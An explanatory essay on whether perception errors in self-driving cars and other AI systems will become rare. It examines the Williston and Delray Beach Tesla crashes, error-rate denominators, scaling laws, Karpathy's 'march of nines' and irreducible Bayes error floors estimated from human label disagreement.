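# Will AI perception errors become rare as systems improve?

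## The white trailer crash and what counts as a perception error

In machine perception, a computer turns readings from cameras, radar or other sensors into a description of its surroundings, such as "a truck, 90 meters ahead, moving left to right". Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and programs that read medical scans all depend on it. A perception error is a mistake in that description that matters for what the system does next. It is usually harmless if a car's software places a parked van ten centimeters from its true position, but dangerous if the software fails to detect a van in the car's path.

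Engineers have made such errors much less frequent since the early 2010s. Some people think better sensors, more data and better models will eliminate them for practical purposes. Others think some errors are unavoidable because sensors receive limited information and new situations keep arising.

Much of the public argument goes back to a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, the first known death in a Tesla with its Autopilot system engaged. The common account, that the computer mistook a white truck for the sky, rests largely on one sentence from the manufacturer, and two federal investigations complicate it.

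### What happened at Williston

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A 40-year-old man was traveling east in a 2015 Tesla Model S on US Highway 27A, a four-lane road that has a median but also side roads and driveways opening directly onto it. He had Autopilot on, so cruise control kept the set speed and slowed for traffic ahead while a steering function kept the car in its lane. Just under two minutes before the crash, he raised the set speed to 74 mph; the limit was 65. The car recorded no further action from him.

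An oncoming truck pulling a refrigerated semitrailer turned left across the eastbound lanes toward a side road. The car hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which sheared off the car's roof. The car's driver died and the truck driver was unhurt. Neither the driver nor the car had braked, and the collision warning had not sounded.

There was time to react. The road crests west of the intersection, and the NTSB calculated from its profile a clear line of sight of 1,132 feet, or up to 10.4 seconds at the car's speed. *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of a defect investigation by the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that the driver should have been able to see the trailer for at least seven seconds. A car at 74 mph covers about 760 feet in that time, well over the distance it needs to brake hard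 to a stop on a dry road.

Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of that trip, and the steering wheel sensor detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds of that time. The car displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel. NTSB investigators found no alcohol in the driver's blood, no sign of fatigue and no evidence that he was using any of the devices he carried, although his phone and one laptop were too damaged to examine conclusively. They could not establish why he was inattentive.

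### Tesla, the regulator and the investigators

In its explanation published on 30 June 2016, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles* (2016), Tesla wrote that both the driver and the software had failed to notice "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". This attributes the failure to poor contrast, which suggests that the crash resulted from an unlucky combination of trailer color and lighting.

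NHTSA found no defect because automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its driver does not, was at that time designed for rear-end collisions. The Tesla's camera used a Mobileye EyeQ3 processor, which classified targets with the help of a large dataset of images showing vehicles from behind. NHTSA noted that the side of a trailer would not be a "true" target in that dataset. The radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, and the car would brake automatically only if camera and radar agreed. In NHTSA's track tests after the crash, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing its path. The agency also asked a dozen manufacturers, and none indicated that it had designed its braking systems through model year 2016 for crossing traffic. Tesla likewise told the agency that its system was meant to detect slow,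 slowing and stopped vehicles heading in the same general direction.

The NTSB had the different task of naming a probable cause. It cited the truck driver's failure to yield together with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for so long.

These accounts fit together well enough, since a trailer can be hard to see, missing from the training images and in the way because its driver failed to yield. But little of the claim that the car "misread a truck as sky" can be verified. The NTSB recovered images from the car's memory card, but none related to the crash. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. These conditions do not confirm Tesla's account, but they do not refute it either, because a white panel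 in full sun may well look much like a bright sky to a camera.

"Misread" also implies that the software picked out an object and gave it the wrong label, but the log has no entry showing that the system identified the truck as either a moving or a stationary object. The dummy vehicles on NHTSA's track also got no effective response, even though they had not been set up to blend into the sky, so a red trailer might have fared no better than a white one.

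When a system fails to detect something on the road, that should count as a perception error even if its makers never meant it to detect that thing. Excluding such failures may be right when deciding whether a system is defective, but in a count of perception errors it would let a company lower its error rate by shortening the list of things its cars are supposed to detect. In this crash, the truck was on the road but missing from the car's description of the road, so the car drove on.

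### Delray Beach, three years later

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer crossing US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a crash that closely resembles the one in Williston. The truck came out of a farm driveway at about 11 mph without fully stopping at the stop sign, and the car hit the trailer at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. The crash tore off the car's roof and killed its driver. As in Williston, the car gave no warning, and neither the driver nor the car's systems braked.

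A white surface against a bright background cannot explain the Delray Beach crash. It happened at 6:17 a.m., four minutes before the start of civil twilight, at an intersection without artificial lighting, and the trailer had red-and-white reflective tape along its lower edge.

The Delray Beach car also had eight cameras, three of them facing forward. The Williston car had relied on a forward-looking camera, a radar and short-range ultrasonic sensors. Tesla had also tightened the warnings for drivers who take their hands off the wheel. The tighter warnings made no difference at Delray Beach because the driver had switched on the steering function only 9.9 seconds before impact, and at 69 mph the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds.

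Tesla had announced a larger change in September 2016. According to the company's text in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016), the radar would eventually be able to start mild braking for an object the camera had not detected, once fleet data showed that needless braking would be rare. Tech.co's *Elon Musk on Tesla's Autopilot 8.0* reported that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company believed the update would have saved the Williston driver. Yet after the 2019 crash, Tesla told the NTSB that automatic emergency braking still required matching detections from the camera and radar, and that the two had never matched on the truck. Bloomberg's *Tesla Failed to Fix Autopilot After Fatal Crash, Engineers Say* (2023) reports that several Tesla engineers testified, in a lawsuit by the 2019 driver's family, that nothing had changed for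 crossing traffic.

According to Tesla's account in the NTSB's report, the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat". The Williston record contains no similar statement. The wording suggests that the software may have detected the truck in some camera frames and lost it in others, rather than missing it entirely.

### From sensor to brake

Detecting and tracking are separate steps in a sequence that most automated cars follow in some form.

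1. **Sensors.** A camera records brightness and color at each point of an image. A radar sends out radio waves and works out from the echoes how far away things are and how fast they are approaching.
2. **Detection.** Software decides that some patch of the image, or some cluster of echoes, is an object and not background.
3. **Classification.** The software assigns the object to a kind: car, truck, pedestrian, road sign.
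4. **Tracking.** The software links detections from one moment to the next, so that a series of glimpses becomes one object with a position and a velocity. Many systems also match the camera's objects with the radar's around this stage, a step engineers call sensor fusion.
5. **Prediction.** The software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The Delray Beach truck was 68 feet long and moved at 11 mph, so it needed a little over four seconds to pass any given point, and in that time the car covered about 430 feet. A useful prediction would have been that the lane would still be blocked when the car arrived.
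6. **Planning.** The software chooses a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering and the brakes.

Errors can occur at any step, and early ones affect later steps. If detection fails, there is nothing to classify, and if tracking keeps losing an object, the system has no steady velocity from which to predict its motion. But according to the NTSB, the Williston car, with cruise control on, could still brake for an object in its path that the camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle, as long as the radar had detected it too. So failing to recognize the side of a trailer as a truck does not by itself explain why the car kept going. Either a sensor failed to detect the trailer or the software failed to match the camera and radar detections, and the surviving data do not show which.

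A perception error is a mistake in the description of the scene, which the first four steps produce. It can be a miss, where the system fails to detect a real object or hazard, or a false alarm, where it reports one that isn't there, such as a stopped vehicle where there is only a sign above the road. Ackerman reported in *Fatal Tesla Self-Driving Car Crash Reminds Us That Robots Aren't Perfect* that Musk explained the radar's part in the Williston crash by saying that it ignores what looks like an overhead sign to avoid false alarms. A planning error is a bad choice based on an accurate description, as when the software has the truck's position and speed right but brakes too late. A supervisor's inattention falls outside this sequence of steps.

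The outcome of a crash seldom shows whether the error was in perception or planning. In a later investigation, NHTSA analyzed sixteen crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had struck emergency or road maintenance vehicles. The collision warning came on just before impact in most of them, and emergency braking intervened in about half. In those cases the software had evidently registered a hazard beforehand. It may have registered the hazard too late, which would be a perception error, or registered it in time but responded too late, which would be a planning error.

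Human supervision also makes perception errors harder to count. Driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot or its later FSD (Supervised), steer and brake while a person must supervise. Driverless systems, such as Waymo's robotaxis, drive with no human responsible for watching the road. When a driver assistance system misses something, a crash normally follows only if the supervisor fails at the same moment. Suppose drivers are inattentive at one miss in a hundred, and attentive drivers always step in. Then each crash represents a hundred misses, ninety-nine of which the driver caught. A low crash rate for a driver assistance system is therefore weak evidence of good perception. A driverless system's crash record is better evidence because nobody in the car corrects the software's mistakes.

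### Rare per what?

Errors can only be called rare relative to a denominator, such as miles driven. In its statement on the Williston crash, Tesla used miles driven to suggest that Autopilot was safe. It said this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles with Autopilot active, compared with one death in every 94 million miles for all vehicles in the United States and one in about 60 million worldwide.

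The comparison is much weaker than it looks, because one death is too few to estimate a rate precisely. The standard 95 percent interval for a count of one runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, so one death in 130 million miles is consistent with anything from one per 23 million miles to one per five billion. The miles also differ in kind, since Tesla told owners to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, while the national figure covers all roads and cars of all ages. The ratio also counts only deaths, which are a small and unrepresentative sample of perception errors.

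NHTSA also had trouble with denominators. In its closing report, the agency stated that the rate of airbag-deployment crashes in Teslas fell by almost 40 percent after the installation of Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. According to a footnote, the calculation used all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not the driver had the system on. Quality Control Systems Corporation's *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) disputed the figure.

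An error can look rare when counted per mile but common when counted per encounter. Fatal failures to detect a crossing trailer were very rare per mile driven in a 2016 Tesla, but test-track results suggest that the car may normally have failed to detect such a trailer when it met one. The per-mile rate stayed low because drivers seldom meet a trailer broadside on a highway, and most of them brake when they do.

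Even with a sound error rate per mile, the number of errors depends on how many miles are driven. A hypothetical system might make one dangerous miss every 10 million miles, in cars that each cover 12,000 miles a year. The owner of one car could expect to wait more than 800 years for a miss. A fleet of 50,000 such cars would drive 600 million miles a year and produce 60 misses, while a fleet of 5 million would drive 60 billion miles and produce 6,000. If engineers cut the rate of misses by 90% while the fleet grew from 50,000 to 5 million, the yearly total would still rise from 60 to 600. Errors that seem rare to the owner of one car could therefore reach a regulator several times a week, because the regulator receives reports from the whole fleet.

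### Three meanings of "become rare"

People who say perception errors will become rare may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that next year's system will make fewer errors per mile than this year's on comparable roads. Ackerman's 2016 article quotes Tesla saying roughly this, that the probability of injury decreases as miles accumulate and the software accounts for "increasingly rare events".

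A stronger claim is that the error rate approaches zero, eventually dropping below any given level. A falling rate does not imply this. Errors per billion miles might go 100, 75, 62.5, 56.25 and so on, with each drop half the size of the last, in which case the rate falls forever but never gets below 50. A rate that instead loses a quarter each time, going 100, 75, 56, 42 and so on, does approach zero. The two series start with the same two numbers and are still close at the third, so a few years of good progress can fit either one. Ackerman accepted the weaker claim but rejected this one, because he thought it unrealistic to expect the probability of injury ever to reach zero, given how variable roads and people are.

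The total error rate combines many kinds of failure, and engineers can eliminate one kind while others remain or appear. Ackerman wrote that each kind of accident "only has to happen once", because a software fix would reach every car and no Tesla on Autopilot would make the same mistake again.

The 2019 Delray Beach crash is the obvious test of that prediction, but the result depends on how broadly we define the kind of error. The crash was something new if the kind is "white trailer under a bright sky", but if it is "trailer across a highway", the same mistake killed a second driver. The broader definition seems better because it fits what NHTSA found about the design of these systems, and an engineer fixing the problem would presumably work on crossing vehicles rather than white paint. Even so, the crash does not show that fixes fail to hold, because according to the engineers' testimony,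 Tesla had made no change for crossing traffic.

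## The case that improvement will make these errors rare

Cars on Autopilot drove under crossing trailers in 2016 and again in 2019, but optimists see no reason why such failures should last. The best-known case for their view comes from Elon Musk and from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. It has four premises:

1. People drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) can be enough.
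2. Error falls predictably as engineers add training data, enlarge the model and spend more computation.
3. A person who learns from a mistake improves one driver, but a correction to the software reaches every car.
4. Machines do not get tired or distracted.

If all four hold, perception errors should keep falling until machines make far fewer than people do. Musk expects that outcome and was "essentially, 100% confident" that Tesla could make unsupervised driving much safer than human driving, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

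### Eyes and a brain

Musk and Karpathy made the argument from human vision at a Tesla event in April 2019. As Miller recounts in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Musk called lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, "a fool's errand". Karpathy reminded the audience that they had driven there without shooting lasers out of their eyes. He argued that vision should suffice because people built the roads for drivers who look at them, so signs, signals and lane markings all carry information in visible light. Tesla made the same point on an earnings call in early 2024, describing roads as designed for "biological neural nets and eyes", according to Teslarati.

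Human drivers show that a system can drive at a human level with vision as its main source of information, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks lidar is necessary in principle. But cameras and today's networks differ from human eyes and brains. Miller points out that the eye has separate receptors for dim light and that cameras still cannot match its performance in the dark. Drivers also hear sirens and feel the tires lose grip. And since people miss things too, their example can only show that human-level error is possible. Musk needs the other premises to reach "much safer than human".

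Tesla now also cites its driving record. In Sina Finance's *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of self-driving software, says that its robotaxis have driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised without a major accident, and that this proves cameras are enough. That is too few miles to prove much. Miller reports Tesla's own estimate that the average American driver has a major collision about every 505,000 miles, so such a driver would have nearly an even chance of driving 380,000 miles without one.

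In October 2026 Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis run limited hours at night because some pets are hard to see (Lambert 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). His example was "grey kittens" (Tangermann 2026, *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*). The Austin service ran until midnight when it opened in 2025, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*. Tesla later cut that to 10 p.m. and has since extended it to 11. People run over cats at night too, so this doesn't refute the argument from human vision, but it does mean that Tesla itself regards detection in poor light as unfinished.

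The premise about fatigue is true, and it matters. At Williston, a machine with ordinary eyesight and constant attention would have had time to brake. Cameras can also cover every direction at once. But eliminating inattention does not reduce how often a system misidentifies what is in front of it. Software can also repeat the same error more consistently than a person. A tired driver who misses one trailer will probably see the next, but software that cannot detect a trailer from the side may miss every one until somebody changes the software.

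### How error falls with data

The premise about data has the most measurement behind it. A scaling law is a fitted curve that shows how error falls as data, model size or computation grows. For data, a common form is

error = c + a·N^(−b)

where N is the number of training examples, a sets the height of the curve and b its steepness. The term a·N^(−b) is the reducible part, which shrinks as N grows. The constant c stays put however large N becomes.

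Suppose b is 0.3. Doubling the data then multiplies the reducible part by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, a 19 percent drop. On this curve, more data reliably shrinks the reducible part, but cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150, times as much data. A second tenfold cut takes another factor of 2,150, for a total of about 4.6 million times the original data.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu published one of the founding studies, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, in 2017. They trained models for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasing shares of large datasets. Error followed a power law, the a·N^(−b) part of the formula, in all four areas. Earlier theory had mostly predicted a b of 0.5 or 1, but the measured values were usually between 0.07 and 0.35. Better model designs lowered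 the whole error curve without making it steeper.

The table turns some of their exponents into data requirements, on the generous assumption that c is zero.

| Task | b | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.128 | 225 times | 65 million times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 10 times | 2,200 times |
| Image recognition, first guess correct | 0.309 | 9 times | 1,700 times |
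| Image recognition, correct answer among five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times | 110 times |

Both image rows are for the same kind of model on the same photographs, and differ only in how an error is defined. That difference alone changes the data needed for a tenfold improvement from 1,700 times as much to 110 times as much. The curve for one kind of error is therefore a poor guide to how fast another kind will disappear.

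No one in that study observed a tenfold cut in image errors either. The models did little better than guess until they had about 25 pictures of each kind of object, and the largest training set had 800. The power law therefore rests on a 32-fold range of data, over which the fitted error falls to roughly a third of its starting value. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) tested how well such curves extrapolate, using models with a sixteenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and an eighth of the data to predict the error at full size. On a standard image dataset, the predictions were off by less than 5 percent on average. That is impressive for an eightfold jump in data, but a 2,150-fold jump is equivalent to nearly four of those in a row, with no measurements along the way to check the predictions.

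### Scaling laws for driving

Waymo has tested whether similar curves hold for driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models to predict how vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians would move over the next 11 seconds. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. The data came from 447,000 hours and about 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers.

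Prediction error fell as a power law as the researchers used more computation, C, for training. The best way to divide that computation was to increase model size as C^0.63 and the number of training examples as C^0.44. With a hundred times the computation, a team should use a model about 18 times as large and about 8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so driving models seem to need a lot of data for their size.

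The researchers then had the models drive in simulation. A run failed if the simulated car collided or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Models trained with more computation also failed less often. A model can get better at predicting recorded traffic without getting better at driving through it, so this result is good evidence for the optimists.

The study is only indirect evidence about perception, though, because its models received a finished description of the scene, with the position, speed and size of each road user, instead of camera images. It therefore measured only prediction and planning. A larger model could not have restored a trailer that the perception software had missed.

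There is less research on perception itself. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yao and others that scaled up a perception model separately, with much less computation. Results improved with model size, but the largest models overfitted, meaning they learned quirks of the training data that did not carry over to new scenes. The Waymo team also describes a 2024 study by Zheng and others, who trained a system covering both perception and planning on 30,000 hours of driving. Zheng and others also found that performance followed a power law in the amount of data.

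Even Waymo's curves began to flatten. Adding a constant to the power law made it fit significantly better, both for prediction error and for simulated failures. That constant is a c above zero, which fits the opposing view that more data will not remove all error. The researchers, however, suspect that it comes mostly from limited data, overlapping training examples and a sparse description of the scene, all of which engineers can improve. Their data cannot show whether they are right, because a permanent floor and a temporary one look the same on the curve.

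Average error rates can also fall while a rare kind of error stays as common as before. For example, a system might meet a million objects, 100 of them trailers lying across the road, and miss 10,000 ordinary objects and all 100 trailers. If it misses 1,000 ordinary objects and all 100 trailers after retraining, its total misses have fallen by 89 percent, but it is no better at detecting trailers. Real training data make this problem more likely because, as Baniodeh and colleagues note, uneventful driving such as going straight dominates them. Their count of simulated failures also combines collisions with runs in which the car was only too slow, so collisions may not fall as fast as the total.

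An optimist can answer that engineers can choose which data to add instead of adding it at random. If the system misses trailers, they can find more examples of trailers. Zheng and others reportedly got large gains by including more examples of rare situations. Engineers have to know what to look for, and the fleet can help them find out.

### One correction for every car

At the 2019 event Karpathy described a "data engine", in which engineers identify situations that the software handles badly, collect similar examples from customers' cars, retrain the network on them and send the new version to the whole fleet. By Miller's figures, Tesla then had over a billion miles from cars with Autopilot, against about 10 million for Waymo. A situation that arises once in 10 million miles would have turned up about a hundred times in Tesla's miles and once in Waymo's. No human driver gets that much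 experience or can pass it on to a million others overnight.

A Waymo recall is a recent example of the mechanism, though the fault was not clearly a perception error. In May 2026, according to TradingPedia's *Musk Plans Fast US Expansion of Tesla Driverless Fleet* (2026), the company recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because they might drive onto flooded roads with higher speed limits. One finding led to action on every affected car, but all of those cars had carried the same risk until then.

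The process starts only when somebody notices an error. In a driver assistance system, a driver who grabs the wheel marks the moment for the engineers. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to do this, and if it fails to detect an object outside its path, its log may look like that of any uneventful trip. So engineers learn most readily from errors with visible consequences, and they can easily overlook harmless near-misses that could have warned them.

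Retraining also carries a risk. Because it adjusts a network's parameters together, a version that has learned to detect trailers may do worse on something the old one handled well, so engineers have to test everything again. The company also has to make the correction, and according to its own engineers' testimony, Tesla had not done so for crossing traffic before the Delray Beach crash. The argument from fleet learning is strong for errors that a company knows about and works diligently to correct, since human drivers have no comparable way to correct theirs.

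### Karpathy's nines

Karpathy later gave a more sober account of improvement in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, calling it a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, 99 percent is two nines, and 99.9 percent is three. He said that each nine takes the same amount of work, and that his team at Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there.

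After k nines the error rate is 10^(−k), so if each nine takes the same amount of work, that amount keeps cutting errors tenfold. The scaling law gives a less hopeful picture. With b at 0.3, each new nine would need 2,150 times as much data as the one before, which no team can keep collecting for long by logging more miles. If 5.6 million miles of driving (the size of Waymo's training set) were enough for one nine, the next would take about 12 billion. That is more than 50 times the 220 million autonomous miles that The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* gives for Waymo's fleet through March 2026. The work per nine can stay constant only if engineers also gain from other sources, such as better sensors, better models and well-chosen examples.

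Karpathy's account therefore supports an error rate that keeps falling with no obvious stopping point, but it doesn't support the idea that the work is nearly over. He told Patel that self-driving is "not even near done". He was cautious partly because he had taken a flawless ride in an early Waymo around 2014, thought the technology was very close, and then watched it take another decade. A single perfect ride is what we would expect even from a system with one or two nines of reliability. His remark was about more than perception, as he was also considering the small number of cars, their cost and the remote staff who assist them, and he admitted that he did not know the details of Waymo's system.

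According to Sina Finance, Musk said on Tesla's July 2026 earnings call that the path to "five nines", or 99.999 percent, was the only real constraint on the robotaxi business. He did not say what the percentage would measure. Per mile, it would mean one failure every 100,000 miles. The American death rate that Tesla cited in 2016, one per 94 million miles, corresponds to almost eight nines per mile. At a rate of two or three nines every five years, each nine takes 20 to 30 months, so going from five nines to eight would take five to seven and a half years. Most failures kill nobody, so a system could match that death rate with fewer than eight nines against failures of every kind. Even so, a team could cut failures tenfold every couple of years and still have years of work left.

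Musk has forecast much faster progress than this. In 2019 he predicted that over a million Teslas would have complete self-driving features by the middle of 2020. Later, according to The Standard, he said robotaxis would be available to half the US population by the end of 2025. Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at a wild fix for Robotaxi's biggest weather problem* (2026) reports that Tesla's unsupervised service reached its eighth city in November 2026, while its engineers were still considering how to keep water off the cameras. These missed dates are a good reason to distrust anyone who names the year when errors will become rare, though they aren't evidence that errors have stopped falling.

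Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is also an impression from his five years, and he was not sure whether he had seen two nines or three. The pattern cannot hold forever if the error floor, c, is above zero. If the floor were one error per 10 million miles, no amount of work would achieve an eighth nine per mile. Engineers nearing that floor would find each nine harder to get than the last, and two or three nines are too few to show whether that has begun.

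## The case that some error can never be removed

A flattening error curve does not show whether its floor is permanent. There is a separate argument that part of the floor has to be, and it applies to any model, however large:

1. A sensor delivers limited information about a scene.
2. Two scenes that call for different descriptions can therefore produce the same reading.
3. Software that has only the reading must describe both scenes in the same way.
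4. If both scenes actually occur, the description is sometimes wrong.

Suppose that a small patch of bright, featureless pixels from a car's camera comes from the sky 97% of the time and from the side of a trailer the other 3%. Software that always reports "sky" is wrong on 3% of these patches, and software that always reports "trailer" is wrong on 97%. Mixing the two answers would not reduce the errors. If the software reported "sky" on a random 97% of the patches and "trailer" on the rest, it would be wrong on 5.8% of them, nearly twice as often as if it always reported "sky".

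A proof of the general rule appears in *Probe Before You Preach* (2026), a paper on working out a pupil's misconception from a wrong answer in algebra. Two misconceptions can lead to the same answer, much as two scenes can produce the same pixels. On any given input, a classifier's chance of error is at least one minus the probability of the likeliest class, and always choosing that class achieves this minimum. Averaging the minimum over all inputs gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any method can reach on a given task with a given kind of input:

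Bayes error = E[1 − max P(k | x)]

Here x is the reading and P(k | x) is the probability that the true class is k given that reading. The maximum is the probability of the most likely class, and E averages over readings, weighted by how often each occurs. For the bright patch, the term in brackets is 1 − 0.97, or 0.03. If 1 in 10,000 patches are like this, they add 0.0001 × 0.03 to the Bayes error, which is 3 in a million.

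### Why processing cannot restore lost information

Sharpening the bright patch before it reaches the classifier cannot bring the error rate below 3%, because that is the minimum for any rule that gets from the original patch to an answer, and the sharpening program and the classifier together are just another such rule. A program trained on many photographs might draw a crisp trailer edge into the patch, but it would draw the same edge if the patch came from the sky, because its input would be the same. Processing does help real systems a great deal, by making better use of information that the sensor has already captured.

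Two camera images almost never match pixel for pixel, so *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio, 2026) groups inputs that differ by no more than the measurement noise. A large enough network could still learn different answers for two nearly identical images, but its output would then change abruptly between them, so a tiny disturbance could flip it. The paper also shows that, under standard statistical assumptions, a model whose training error falls below the floor will do worse on new data. The size of the floor depends on how much noise the researcher allows for, so it is partly a matter of judgment.

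The perception software could report "97% sky, 3% trailer" instead of choosing one, and that report would be perfectly accurate. The planning software would still have to brake or carry on, and if it braked every time, it would brake for empty sky in 97 cases out of 100. Reporting probabilities is good practice because it lets the car slow down when a mistake would be dangerous, but it moves much of the problem from perception to planning.

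A short run without errors doesn't refute the argument either. Software that always reports "sky" has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 100 of these patches. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), a set of tests with exactly known class probabilities, distinguishes accuracy on a particular sample, which can exceed the theoretical limit by luck, from expected accuracy, which cannot.

### A tiny floor can include many missed trailers

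Three errors in a million patches can still be a large share of the patches that show a rare object. Suppose that only 10 patches in a million come from trailers. Three of those ten then look like the ambiguous patch, and the most accurate rule reports all three as sky. The rule misses 30% of the trailer patches, even though it makes the fewest errors possible on patches that look like the ambiguous one.

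When one class is very rare, a classifier that always gives the common answer scores close to perfect without having learned anything. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) point out this general weakness of the plain error rate in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*. They therefore also estimate the floor for other measures, including the balanced error rate, which averages the share of real objects missed and the share of non-objects reported as objects.

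Switching to the balanced error rate reverses the best answer for the bright patch, even though the patch is as ambiguous as before. Reporting "sky" misses 30% of trailers, which adds 15 percentage points to the balanced error. Reporting "trailer" misses none of these trailers and raises a false alarm on 97 of every million patches, which adds about 0.005 points. So a low Bayes error should reassure people only once they know which mistakes it includes and how heavily it weights them.

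### Estimating the floor from human disagreement

Nobody knows the true probabilities outside invented examples. In *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) proposed a simple way to estimate the lowest possible error rate for questions with two possible answers. Many people label each image, and the estimate is the share who gave the less popular answer, averaged over all images. If 40 of 50 people see an animal and 10 see a vehicle, that image contributes 0.2. The method requires only the votes, not a model or the images.

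They first applied it to CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 tiny test images, after merging the original ten classes into two groups, such as animals and artifacts. A Vision Transformer, a type of neural network then near the top of the rankings, had an error rate below the estimated floor, which looked impossible. Its error in separating animals from artifacts was 0.05%, or five images in 10,000.

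The network's error stayed below the estimated minimum on a fresh set of images, which counted against the researchers' suspicion that it had in effect been fitted to the test images. A better explanation was that the two sets of labels were made differently. The original labels came from web searches for full-size pictures, while the people who labeled CIFAR-10H saw only versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which are harder to recognize. When the researchers scored the network against labels drawn from the CIFAR-10H votes, its error was equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it. They concluded that the network had reached the minimum, or was about to.

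Ishida and colleagues also collected about 67 labels per image for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothing. They estimated the error floor at 3.478%, while an ordinary network, ResNet-18, had an error of 3.852%. If that estimate is right, about nine tenths of the network's errors were unavoidable. But the workers earned 6 to 8 cents for every ten images, and half of them spent no more than 78 seconds on each set of ten. Haste probably caused some of their disagreement, which would make the estimated floor too high.

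A follow-up by Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, examines both sources of distortion. Having few votes per image makes the estimate too low on average. For 50 votes, they proved that the shortfall is at most 0.276 percentage points, compared with 55.7 under the earlier bound. However, 0.276 points is still more than five times the Vision Transformer's error rate.

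The shrunken images push the estimate the other way. To correct for this, the researchers ranked the images by vote share and used the original labels to work out how often images at each point in the ranking belonged to the class. This brought the CIFAR-10 estimate down to a far more plausible figure. The correction works if the votes put the images in the right order, even if people are too unsure about all of them. Other corrections can be badly wrong. If two classes are equally common and perfectly distinguishable, a method that assigned every image a probability of 50% would be right on average but would give an error floor of 50%, when the true floor is zero.

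Estimates for text are just as sensitive to method. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about a third of the error on GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labeled by emotion, is unavoidable for any model. The figure varies with the estimator and the number of people who label each text.

Current models seem to have reached the error floor on some easy questions about tiny pictures. This is evidence that floors exist and that models can get close to them. It gives little idea of how high the floor is for a car, which uses larger images and captures the same object many times while approaching it.

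### Wrong labels, ambiguous images and plain errors

ImageNet is a closer match to the everyday world. Its standard test has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, from snakes to barbershops, and models have misclassified some of them for years. People who have examined these photographs found an explanation for the errors other than a permanent limit on accuracy.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers on the test and found 1,892 photographs that every one of them got wrong. Using a new set of human labels, which gave a clear verdict on 1,833 of these, Guo sorted them as follows:

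| What the new labels showed | Share |
|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 61% |
| The label was right, but the photograph showed several labeled objects | 26% |
| The label was right, there was one object, and no model named it | 11% |

Wrong labels in a test set limit how far a model's measured error can fall, but not its real error. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled ImageNet and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, so a model that reproduced those labels perfectly would be wrong about one photograph in about eight.

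Photographs with several objects do have a Bayes error in the strict sense, because a model cannot tell from a picture of a barbershop with a television which of the two the label refers to. According to Volkov and colleagues, the original label usually depended on the search term used to find the picture. But this ambiguity comes from asking for a single label, and it disappears if the model may name any object present. Ishida and colleagues did not apply their method to ImageNet because their definition of Bayes error assumes one correct label per image.

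Most of the remaining 11% (204 photographs, or 0.4% of the test) are probably plain errors. People could identify the object, so the photograph must usually have contained enough information, although the annotators also had reference pictures and suggestions from other models. All 66 classifiers failed on these images, but a future classifier might succeed.

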